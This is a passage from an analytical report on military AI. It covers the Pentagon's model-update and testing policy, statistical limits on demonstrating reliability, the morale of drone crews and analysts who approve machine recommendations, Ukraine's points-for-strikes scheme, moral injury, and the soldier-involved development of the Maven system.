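Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due by 3 October. The memorandum also requires agencies to prevent companies from materially changing a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander therefore shouldn't find that a supplier has replaced a tested model overnight. But the government can approve a new version quickly, and the January target encourages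 it to do so.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that NSPM-11 favours speed over the staff and facilities needed for assurance. The memorandum does indeed direct no funding to that work. But the paper also says that the memorandum mandates deploying new models within a month. The memorandum's public text contains no such deadline; the 30-day target comes from the January strategy. The paper's claim that no office is responsible for assurance is also not quite right. The memorandum tells the director of national intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit the test methods. Kane and Chaudhry may have meant that no single office is responsible for all of the assurance work, which is true.

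### Does testing cost more than it saves?

The argument for speed is stronger than the slogans used to promote it. If a new system is better than the old one, people keep suffering from the old one's mistakes while the new one is tested. The Navy's long delay in fitting ground collision avoidance to its F/A-18s is an example.

Using AI on real work also produces evidence that a laboratory can't. Hegseth wants to put AI "in operators' hands" and collect their feedback "within days not years". Operators will try things that testers didn't think of, in weather nobody simulated. Some jobs carry little risk, such as drafting a report to Congress, because someone can fix a bad draft before Congress sees it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says AI can cut the work on such a report from 200 hours to five, according to Rogelberg.

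A new model version has no record of its own. Its developer may have made it better at writing but worse at reading maps. The older version's record is still some evidence, because the two probably share much of their training, but nobody knows how much of that record applies to the new version until someone tests it. In May the Pentagon also expanded its list of suppliers for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not added evaluation staff or facilities to match. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 versions a year to examine.

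To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a headquarters uses a model that gives 50 wrong answers a month. Nine in ten new versions would give 40, but one in ten would give 250. The headquarters can test a new version for a month before using it, or adopt it at once and go back to the old one if it proves worse.

| What the headquarters does | Average wrong answers in that month |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old version while testing the new one | 50 |
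| Adopts the new version and takes a month to notice if it is bad | 61 |
| Adopts the new version and notices within three days if it is bad | 43 |

Adopting new versions quickly works better only if the headquarters can spot a bad one within days, so anyone who wants fast adoption should also want more checking of output after a system enters service. The calculation also gives every error the same weight. That may be acceptable for draft reports, but if an error leads to a strike on the wrong building, returning to the old version three days later doesn't undo the damage.

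Kane and Chaudhry add that operators learn to distrust a model and work around it when nobody has identified how it fails. Some surely will, but others may keep using a bad model. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, many people followed an adviser that had been wrong every time.

Testing doesn't always have to be slow either. Smith (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, recalls that researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had a vision system trained to identify tanks in lush green country. A relatively small experiment showed that it was no use in a desert. A month might be enough to find a failure that obvious, but proving that a system almost never fails takes far longer.

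The strategy's results are also hard to judge so far. It set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, which include developing AI agents for battle management and decision support. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and said nothing about the projects' status.

### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

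The Pentagon had already paid for research on how to measure trust. In 2023 its research office and the Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were then "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems". The center was to develop such standards and work with all the armed services.

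The center started with about $20 million. A few weeks before the launch, Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for it, said she hoped to sustain the funding in the 2025 budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Sablon (2025) still listed the center in slides for a talk that June.

CaTE's main public product seems to be a guidebook from April 2025 by Andrew Mellinger and three co-authors. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a set of online research notes, describes it as recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, with an emphasis on trustworthiness and operators' trust. Like Directive 3000.09, the guidebook is more about weapons than advice.

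The center also assigned an Army laboratory to measure soldiers' trust in armed robots and drones. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live firing. They wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones were too general for combat and drew mainly on civilians or inexperienced young troops. In some of the new questions, soldiers had to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as covering fire.

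The questionnaire did not work well. When the team analysed which answers went together, they found four groups, one of which made little sense. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". Some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The team plans to use these results to improve the next version.

One of the live events could have produced more useful evidence. Eighteen soldiers used a drone that dropped training rounds, in three groups that had different levels of success. Well-calibrated trust should have been higher in the groups whose drones performed better. Mezzacappa and colleagues did not report whether it was, and were still analysing their data. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and only four of six soldiers finished practising with a gun-carrying robot because it malfunctioned. Live trials of this kind produce a few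 dozen results at most.

There is little sign that anyone outside the project uses the center's work. The Pentagon's own guidebook on testing autonomous systems came out five months after the center's, and its long reference list includes Hawley's history of Patriot but nothing from the center. A weapons programme could be using the center's methods without announcing it, so the work may have had more influence than the public record shows. Still, it has not yet produced a public standard that a commander could use to decide when to let an AI adviser do more.

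### Widening a role in stages

A commander could tie each expansion of the AI's role to evidence. At first the AI would run in what engineers call shadow mode. It would receive the same information as the staff and record its recommendations, but the staff would decide without seeing them. Evaluators would later compare the AI's recommendations and the staff's decisions with the facts, where they could establish them. This stage is safe because nobody can follow bad advice they haven't seen. It also avoids a problem with checks like the one on Lavender's list, where the people judging the names may have known the machine's conclusions.

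In shadow mode, evaluators can't observe the result of an AI-recommended plan that nobody carries out. Agreement with the staff doesn't prove the AI right, because both could have relied on the same outdated file. Evaluators also can't learn at this stage how people will behave once they see the advice.

Next, the staff would see the AI's recommendations and check every one. Where time allowed, they would record their own answer before seeing the AI's, as participants do in most experiments on reliance. Evaluators could then count how often the AI's advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. They could also plant errors in an exercise, as with Maven's reviewers, to measure what share the staff catch.

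In the third stage, people would check only a sample. The sample has to be random, because operators who choose what to check tend to pick whatever looks odd and miss errors that look normal. Sampling could suit image labels or supply forecasts, where someone can correct a mistake later. It makes much less sense for strikes, and an army could reasonably decide that a targeting aid should never go beyond the second stage, however good its record.

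The commander should set the conditions for stepping back before the system enters service, because it's hard to do so calmly in a war. They might include:

- an error that did, or could have done, serious harm
- more errors in the checked sample than an agreed limit
- a new model version, a new sensor or a move to a different region
- signs that the enemy is deceiving the system
- a fall in the share of planted errors that checkers catch

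An error limit has to allow for chance. Suppose the rule is to reduce the AI's role after two or more errors in 500 checked outputs. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of doing so unnecessarily is about 9%. If the rate has risen to 1 in 100, the chance of triggering the rule is 96%. With 1,000 outputs a day and a 5% sample, the 500 checks take ten days. At the higher rate, the system would make about 100 errors in those ten days, and nearly all would go unchecked. A larger sample would catch the problem sooner.

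A headquarters that has lost the people who used to do the work by hand also can't easily return to checking every AI output. But an agreed rule for reducing the AI's role might prevent an overreaction like the one after the second Patriot shootdown.

A hypothetical medical pilot shows the same stages in an easier setting. Suppose an AI can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

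The stages resemble the military ones, but the task is much easier to supervise. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, a patient with a bad reaction can complain, and nobody is trying to fool the AI. The pilot's thresholds are also based only on the number of patients. A targeting aid would need a limit on errors too, because 50 mistakes in 500 cases would be a reason to stop.

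### The rule of three

Even 500 cases without a mistake are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

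| Uses without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

After 100 prescriptions without an error, the imaginary acne system's error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. Error rates like these may be tolerable for acne cream. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

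A good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need about 4,750 trials to support the same claim. A commander shouldn't treat a single failure as proof that the system fails more often than once in 1,000 trials.

The rule also depends on three assumptions that are hard to meet in military use. The first is that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 3,000 trials with no observed failures support a limit of 1 in 500. The second is that the trials are independent. A hundred images of one convoy on one afternoon are much closer to one trial than to a hundred, because whatever causes an error in the first image will probably cause one in the rest. The third is that the trials resemble the conditions of use.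 If only 300 of the 3,000 took place in smoke, the limit for smoke is 1 in 100. A contractor could meet a target of 3,000 trials by running easy cases, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

The failure rate must also stay the same, but an update may change it. Strictly, testers would have to start again with each new version. If a new one arrived every 30 days, they would need 100 scored trials a day to finish before the next. That's feasible for software that labels stored images with known answers, since a computer can run 3,000 of them in an afternoon. Testers should keep some of those images secret, though, or developers may tune the new version to the test. For advice on live operations, 3,000 independent cases with known answers might take years to collect. The Pentagon could keep a tested version for dangerous tasks and use newer ones for office work, but the strategy's 30-day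 target doesn't distinguish between the two.

An enemy can raise the failure rate without touching the software. Suppose a system passes 3,000 trials, and the enemy then finds a paint pattern that fools it half the time. If one vehicle in ten carries the pattern, the system will fail on at least 5% of vehicles, 50 times the 0.1% limit that its record seemed to support. Every copy of the software shares the weakness, and the enemy has reason to use the pattern more often once it works. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which testers look for such weaknesses. If they find one, the earlier clean trials are no evidence of how the system will handle it, and the staff should go back to checking every output until engineers have fixed it.

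## Drone crews and analysts: feeling like a cog in an automated system

When a commander orders staff to check every AI recommendation, some of them have to spend all day checking. One Israeli officer who approved targets from Lavender told The Guardian of having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer in the same article expressed relief: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." There is good reason to expect work like this to wear down service morale, the long-term commitment to daily duty. But researchers have seldom measured this effect in soldiers, and the closest large studies, of drone crews, suggest that long hours and short staffing matter at least as much.

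### Why approving a machine's choices can sap motivation

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people work willingly and keep at it when a job meets three needs. Autonomy means acting by choice, or for reasons one accepts. Competence means being good at something that takes skill. Relatedness means feeling connected to other people.

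An analyst might once have spent the morning searching drone footage for a missile launcher. The analyst decided where to look, knew how the enemy hid launchers, and could take credit for finding one. Now software might mark 300 objects for the analyst to accept or reject. If the software is right 97% of the time, an analyst who makes no mistakes will correct nine labels and leave 291 unchanged. Those nine corrections may save lives, but most of the day's clicks make no difference. As the software improves, there are even fewer corrections to make, so the job could feel more pointless.

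Under this theory, automation need not harm morale. Autonomy means acting willingly rather than independently, so a soldier can have it while following an order if the reason for the order makes sense. An analyst who has real power to overrule the software, and who later learns that the object in a label they rejected was a school bus, might find the checking satisfying. So the same software could affect morale quite differently in two headquarters.

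The Australian military ethicist Jai Galliott argues in *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems* (2018) that getting soldiers to work with robots is only partly an engineering problem. He uses the idea of a "power process", which means setting goals and acting independently to achieve them, according to *Human-Machine Integration and Service Member Well-being* (2024), a review by Penn State University's Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness. Soldiers who only monitor a highly automated system may lose part of that process, and with it their sense of agency, the feeling that their own choices affect what happens.

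The term "power process" comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who listed its elements as goal, effort, attainment and autonomy. The idea began as social criticism rather than a research finding, though it could still be right. Its most useful addition is effort. An analyst may get less satisfaction from a launcher that software finds in two seconds than from one that took all morning to find, even though the faster result is better for the army.

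### What drone crews and analysts report

The Penn State team wrote its review for a prevention group at Fort Moore, an Army base in Georgia. It found little research on the psychological effects of working with military machines, and the studies it did find were about drone operators, mostly in the US Air Force, and included little about people who check AI recommendations. The team reports more distress among drone and intelligence operators than in comparison groups, along with emotional exhaustion and burnout, but gives no rates or sample sizes. It also repeats the mistaken claim that the Vincennes's computer misidentified the Iranian airliner.

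Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,094 crew members for *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in United States Air Force "Drone" Operators*. About 10.7% reported high distress and 1.6% reported high levels of post-traumatic stress symptoms, both lower than in a 2010 survey. Crews named too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress.

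None of those is automation, but the survey doesn't rule out that automation makes people feel like cogs, because someone who feels useless at work may blame their shift schedule instead. About half of those invited replied, and it's hard to know whether the most stressed people were more likely to reply or too busy to.

Otto and Webber (2013), in *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force*, compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots' rate of new mental health problems was 57% higher, at 25.0 per 1,000 person-years compared with 15.9. After adjustment for age, deployments, time in service and earlier problems, their rate was about 10% higher, and the data were compatible with anything from 10% lower to 50% higher.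 Pilots can lose permission to fly if they report symptoms, so the records probably miss cases in both groups.

That fits the Penn State team's statement that drone pilots have about as much post-traumatic stress as fighter pilots. *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* describes drone crews' risk as "rivalling or exceeding" that of fighter pilots, but the records only weakly support "exceeding".

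It is difficult to apply any of this to an officer who approves AI-generated targets, because drone crews face several strains at once.

| Source of strain | Drone crew | Officer approving AI targets |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating shifts and long hours | Common | Likely in a headquarters that works around the clock |
| Watching people die | Common, often in detail | Depends on whether the officer sees the strike |
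| Isolation from other troops | Common | Less likely in a busy headquarters |
| Little use of skill or choice | Limited, since a person flies the aircraft | Potentially the main problem |

Predator and Reaper crews are in some ways the opposite of cogs, because they see the results of their work. They may watch a man for days, fire the missile and then see what it did. The Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness notes that pilots of traditional aircraft usually know little about their targets and leave soon after firing. For drone crews, seeing the results can be the worst part of the job, so making results more visible won't always help morale.

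Like the imagined analyst, drone crews have limited ability to influence events after someone has authorised them, which the review lists as a source of stress. But the crews' loss of control may come from the chain of command, and it would remain if the aircraft had no automation.

Morale also depends partly on recognition, and drone operators may feel that others see them as technicians rather than warriors. The Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for them, but dropped it after combat veterans were outraged. It later settled for an "R", for remote, on certain noncombat medals. RAND's *Considering Military Culture and Values When Adopting AI* (2020) draws on the episode to speculate that, over the coming decades, the armed forces and the public may value people less as they move from fighting to supervising machines.

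To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would need to compare two groups of analysts who worked the same shifts and watched the same footage, where only one group had software to mark objects. If morale fell only in the group with the software, the shifts and footage couldn't explain the drop.

### Sense of agency under machine advice

Laboratory experiments can vary the automation while keeping the rest of the job the same. Some use an effect called intentional binding. When people choose to do something that causes a result, such as pressing a button that plays a tone, they tend to judge the time between the action and the result as shorter than it was. Psychologists treat a stronger effect as an indirect sign of a stronger sense of agency.

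Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had people supervise a simulated aircraft under different autopilot settings. As the automation took over more of the task, the binding weakened and people said they felt less in control. Either measure alone could mislead, so their agreement makes the result more convincing.

An experiment since the Penn State review more closely resembles the job of approving strikes. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's advice influenced their decisions, and with either AI they reported feeling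 less responsible.

The time-perception measure, however, showed a stronger sense of agency when the choice was morally hard. A difficult decision may keep people mentally engaged even as advice lets them share the blame. If so, approving the dullest cases may harm motivation the most, and an army shouldn't expect people who spend the day on easy cases to be fully engaged when a hard one arrives.

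These sessions were short, and a weaker sense of agency for an hour is not the same as low morale. Someone could feel less in control when using an autopilot and still be happy with it.

Studies of civilian workers offer further indirect evidence. *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with nearly 1,200 people. In two, participants came up with ideas while either a person or an algorithm monitored them. Those monitored by the algorithm criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomy when monitored by an algorithm than by a person, but the difference shrank if the algorithm was meant to help them improve rather than judge them.

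Soldiers accept far more supervision than call centre staff and can't simply resign, so the effect may not be the same size for them, but the finding about purpose might still apply. A log of every AI recommendation an officer overruled could be used for training or as evidence for a reprimand, and officers who expect a reprimand have a reason to stop overruling the AI.

### When software directs soldiers

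So far the person has had at least nominal authority over the machine. Military writers often describe people working with AI as a centaur, with a human head directing a powerful body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke predict that many jobs will instead resemble a minotaur, with the machine as the head and people supplying the body. They expect this because software is already good at ranking targets, while robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun.

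Sparrow and Henschke's main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses, where a handheld device tells workers which items to collect and where they are. The software stores goods wherever will save time, so the shelves follow no order a person could learn, and workers couldn't find the items without the software. Even workers with better judgement than the machine have no opportunity to show it. In a second example, software assigns lorry drivers' routes and monitors their driving. Both examples are illustrations and include no measurements of motivation.

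In an army, a gun crew might load a weapon that software aims. Infantry might wear headsets that mark threats using sensors the soldiers can't see. Officially the headset only advises, but a soldier who ignores it could endanger the whole squad, so Sparrow and Henschke expect its advice to become, in effect, an order.

They think the case for this is strong, because machines that assign targets quickly could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives. They consider the objection that a machine can't respect people as more than tools, but reply that human commanders also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, so the difference between human and machine command is smaller than it looks. They still sense something wrong in giving a machine that authority.

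The comparison with human commanders leaves out trust in leaders, on which combat morale partly depends. An officer can explain an order, share the danger and answer for the result. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Sparrow imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint why he is there and hearing, "A computer told me to be here." Sparrow was thinking of how local people would react, but the soldier might also find this a poor reason. A squad that had survived because of the computer's warnings could feel differently.

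Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports a survey experiment with officers at two American war colleges. He randomly assigned them to a baseline group or to one of four groups that read about AI used for battlefield or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. Officers supported minotaur warfare, meaning battlefield decisions under machine oversight, more than the other three uses. They also supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

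Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to back technology they distrust. They could also have judged it risky but necessary because an enemy would have it too. The respondents were mostly majors, colonels and their naval equivalents, who are more likely to adopt such a system than to follow its directions in the field. They were a convenience sample, and the questions covered trust and support but not how it would feel to take the system's orders.

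Junior people are closer to that position. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) question the common assumption that cadets will readily trust AI. On the podcast, Lushenko said their research showed that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they trust AI for strategic decisions. Sparrow warned that people who grow up with a technology may be less critical of it than they should be. Trust is only part of the matter, since a cadet could believe the software is a better tactician than any lieutenant and still hate working for it.

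### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

Under Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, often called e-Points, units upload video of their strikes, analysts in Kyiv verify the strikes, and the units receive points to spend on equipment. People decide the scores, so a machine is not commanding the soldiers. But the government sets and keeps revising a central table of point values, which gives units a reason to prefer one target over another.

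BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* lists 40 points for destroying a tank, 20 for damaging one, and up to 50 for destroying a multiple rocket launcher. As Russia began to attack with small groups on foot or on motorbikes, the reward for killing a soldier rose from 2 points to 6. If the tank's value stayed the same, it fell from the equivalent of 20 soldiers to fewer than seven. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as much as killing one, partly because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

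Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister, says motivation visibly changes when the values change. He presumably means that units go after different targets. That would show that the incentives work, but not that troops feel better about their service.

The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. Volodymyr, of a territorial defence brigade, said he and his comrades liked the scheme because the points replaced drones they had lost. Jack, from a mechanised brigade, said little else motivated his worn-out men and called it "a decent motivation". Snake said it did not solve the basic problem: "Points won't stop people fleeing from the military." Dymytro complained that units spent too much time trying to claim one another's hits and sometimes attacked vehicles that were already disabled. He thought the scheme turned even their own deaths into profit.

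Dymytro's complaint about disabled vehicles follows from the point values. If a destroyed tank earns more than a damaged one, a second drone can gain points by finishing off a tank that no longer threatens anyone. Sometimes that is sensible, because the enemy might recover and repair the tank. But the strike earns the same points whether or not it is useful, so a unit short of drones has an incentive to make it either way.

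Self-determination theory gives another reason for caution. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments and found that rewards people expected for doing a task tended to reduce their interest in it afterwards, while positive feedback increased it. Most of those tasks were pleasant ones such as puzzles, so the finding may not apply to attack drone crews in Ukraine, who don't fly for fun. The points also buy drones and other equipment, which may help the unit survive. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) makes this point in arguing that the scheme is more than a morale booster. Volodymyr and Jack may value the supplies far more than the score.

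By late April 2026, units had received more than 181,000 items through the scheme that year, and 95% of drone units had signed up, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the scheme now also covers snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation. Units badly need the equipment that the points buy, so wide participation is only weak evidence that they are enthusiastic about the scheme.

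These crews also live very differently from a Reaper crew in Nevada. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman as saying that much of the fighting consists of each side's drone units trying to displace the other's. An operator who is being hunted has little reason to feel detached from the war, whatever the scoring does to morale.

### Technology that troops welcome

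New machines can also raise morale. Canadian infantry first saw tanks in action at Flers-Courcelette in September 1916. The tanks had technical faults, but they protected soldiers against machine guns, and according to *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale*, soldiers often described them as decisive for their courage. This is plausible, since a man who expects machine-gun fire is more willing to advance behind armour.

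A drone that spots an ambush could raise morale in combat, as the tank did by making the infantryman's job safer without taking it over. Software that marks targets, however, takes over part of the analyst's job. AI could therefore make an army's platoons braver and its intelligence analysts more bored, and a single survey of morale might show no change.

AI may also take over unwanted work. SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps* reports that company commanders work days of 12 hours or more, and suggests using AI for routine administration to reduce burnout and keep officers in the Army. Drone crews named extra duties and long hours among their main stresses, which gives the idea some support beyond SCSP's study. The study's peacetime survey of combat officers had only 16 respondents, 11 from the infantry and 5 from the artillery, recruited through LinkedIn, and SCSP calls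 the results a hypothesis. The benefit would disappear if headquarters used the freed hours to ask for more reports.

### Losing the skill

The loss of skill that Pfaff fears in commanders could affect morale as well as judgement. The Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness warns that soldiers who depend on a system may feel inadequate when it fails. In self-determination theory, that is a loss of competence. It might go unnoticed for months while the software works and then appear during a battle.

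Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from medicine, where doctors also search images for things that are easy to miss. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

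If the patients were similar, the doctors became noticeably worse at working without AI within months. But this was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Scanning drone footage is similar enough to the doctors' task that armies should test their analysts for the same effect.

Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that commanders draw a "competence line" by deciding which tasks to hand to machines, which to share with them, and which tasks soldiers must still be able to do unaided. Commanders would then train and test their people accordingly. Some such line seems necessary, because no unit has time to practise everything by hand. Shared tasks are the difficult cases, because staff who stop drafting may become poor judges of the software's drafts. Sharing a task may therefore still require them to practise all of it.

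Regular practice without the machine could also help morale by giving people some work that is clearly their own. But it could lower morale if soldiers see it as a ritual. A navigator who believes satellite navigation will never fail may think an afternoon with a map is a waste of time, so it would help to describe times when the enemy has jammed satellite signals.

### Moral injury

The psychological harm from approving strikes may appear long after the job ends. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest values. It overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder, but it mainly involves guilt, shame and lost trust, whereas post-traumatic stress includes fear reactions such as flashbacks and being easily startled. A person can suffer moral injury without being in danger, so it is relevant to people who work at a screen.

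Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury. Paul Scharre, who popularised the centaur image, reasons that if machines bore the burden of killing, presumably fewer soldiers would suffer it. He also worries about what sort of people we would be if nobody bore that burden. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, doubts that the burden would go away and compares the operator of an autonomous weapon to the commander of a Marine company. The commander can't control what each Marine does after deployment, but still feels responsible if one commits a crime. Operators may feel the same about a machine, especially if they have come to think of it as part of the team.

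The analogy is persuasive up to a point, but a commander trains and knows those Marines, while an operator may receive a weapon that strangers built. Alexander presents the argument as a theoretical exploration and says there is little research on these effects.

An officer who approves an AI's recommendation has a more direct reason for guilt than the operator of an autonomous weapon, because the strike needed the officer's consent. The cadets who felt less responsible when an AI advised them seem to contradict this, but they were answering during an exercise in which nobody died. An officer who feels little guilt when approving a strike may feel a great deal a year later, after learning that it hit the wrong person's house.

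Jonathan Shay, the psychiatrist who coined the term "moral injury", defines it as a betrayal of what's right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. Suppose superiors tell an officer that a target list is 90% accurate and allow 20 seconds for each name. If the officer later discovers that the figure came from an earlier, better list, he or she could feel guilty about the deaths and betrayed by the people who supplied the figure. Counselling might help with the guilt, but the betrayal is a reason for commanders to tell staff what the tests did not cover before asking them to approve anything.

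## Maven exercises and the IVAS headset: involving soldiers in development

People who check a machine's output all day might feel less like cogs if they had helped to build the machine. From 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked with engineers on the Maven Smart System, software that American forces later used in the Iran war, and could switch off what wasn't working. Soldiers had no such power over a new headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), although the Army repeatedly asked for their opinions in the same period and many said it made them feel ill.

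### Ninety days at a time

The 18th Airborne Corps commands several divisions and sends troops to crises at short notice. After nine busy months of such deployments, it concluded that it needed better data, according to DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023). It responded with Scarlet Dragon, an exercise that began in 2020 as a tabletop event in the headquarters basement and now takes place three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War.

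Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an early trial. An algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open, and the system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Passing the target took 743 minutes (more than 12 hours). Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, said it took less than one minute by August 2024.

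*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened in between. Engineers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the corps's exercises, so soldiers soon tried each new version, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the artillery officer in charge, set goals instead of fixed requirements. At least 21 companies took part, and sometimes two competed on the same task. The main contractor used soldiers' feedback to choose new companies, and it also dropped some.

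Companies also sent engineers to sit beside soldiers and marines during exercises. The engineers taught people to use the software and noted which features were useful or frustrating, and some went abroad with the corps. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they told the developers, who improved it for different kinds of weather.

Soldiers could reject the software's labels, choose which algorithms to run and switch an algorithm off, but senior officers decided whether the corps would use Maven at all. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently it handled targets. Judging progress this way gave the engineers freedom to change direction, but it may also have favoured speed over accuracy. If a soldier finds a confirmation window annoying, an engineer can remove it and the next exercise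 will run faster, but the extra mistakes it would have caught are harder to notice than the gain in speed.

Probasco's account should be read with some caution, because the corps shared data with the research project and let its members watch exercises, and most of the people interviewed had helped run or build the system. Soldiers who disliked Maven and avoided it were probably less likely to be interviewed.

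### From disconnecting Maven to clicking "accept"

Maven's first users had little faith in it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's *Project Maven*, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

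Soldiers in the corps were sceptical at first too, and one said the technology didn't work. Probasco reports that experience overcame these doubts, and that operators later switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling. That comes close to calibrated trust, but it only protects against failures that operators can see. They may not notice when an algorithm stops finding a certain kind of vehicle, because the only sign is fewer boxes on the screen.

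O'Callaghan said that in a 2021 test, the AI alone had 44% precision and human analysts had about 85%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. When the AI showed analysts where to look, precision rose above 95%, and the work took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320.

Precision normally means the share of marked objects that are real. If the AI marked 100 objects and 44 were real, 56 were false alarms. To score above 95% while keeping all 44 real ones, the analysts could have let through at most two false ones, so they would have rejected at least 96% of the AI's mistakes. They checked properly, perhaps because the software was wrong too often to trust blindly. But the published figures don't show how many real targets the AI missed, and an analyst who looks only at what the AI marks is unlikely to find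 those.

Later users may have checked less. GZERO Media (2026) recounts Manson's description of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came to trust the system, and then found himself clicking "accept" on one target after another with little idea why the machine had flagged them. The software may have improved enough to justify accepting them, or he may have stopped checking. Someone would have to review a sample of the targets he accepted to find out which.

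### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

In a study published by CSET, Probasco claims that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, but doesn't say how performance was measured or where the 2,000 figure came from. Army Times restated the claim as "the same workload", while CSET summarises it as "artillery firing efficiency". These aren't equivalent, since a cell can handle as many targets as another and still make more mistakes.

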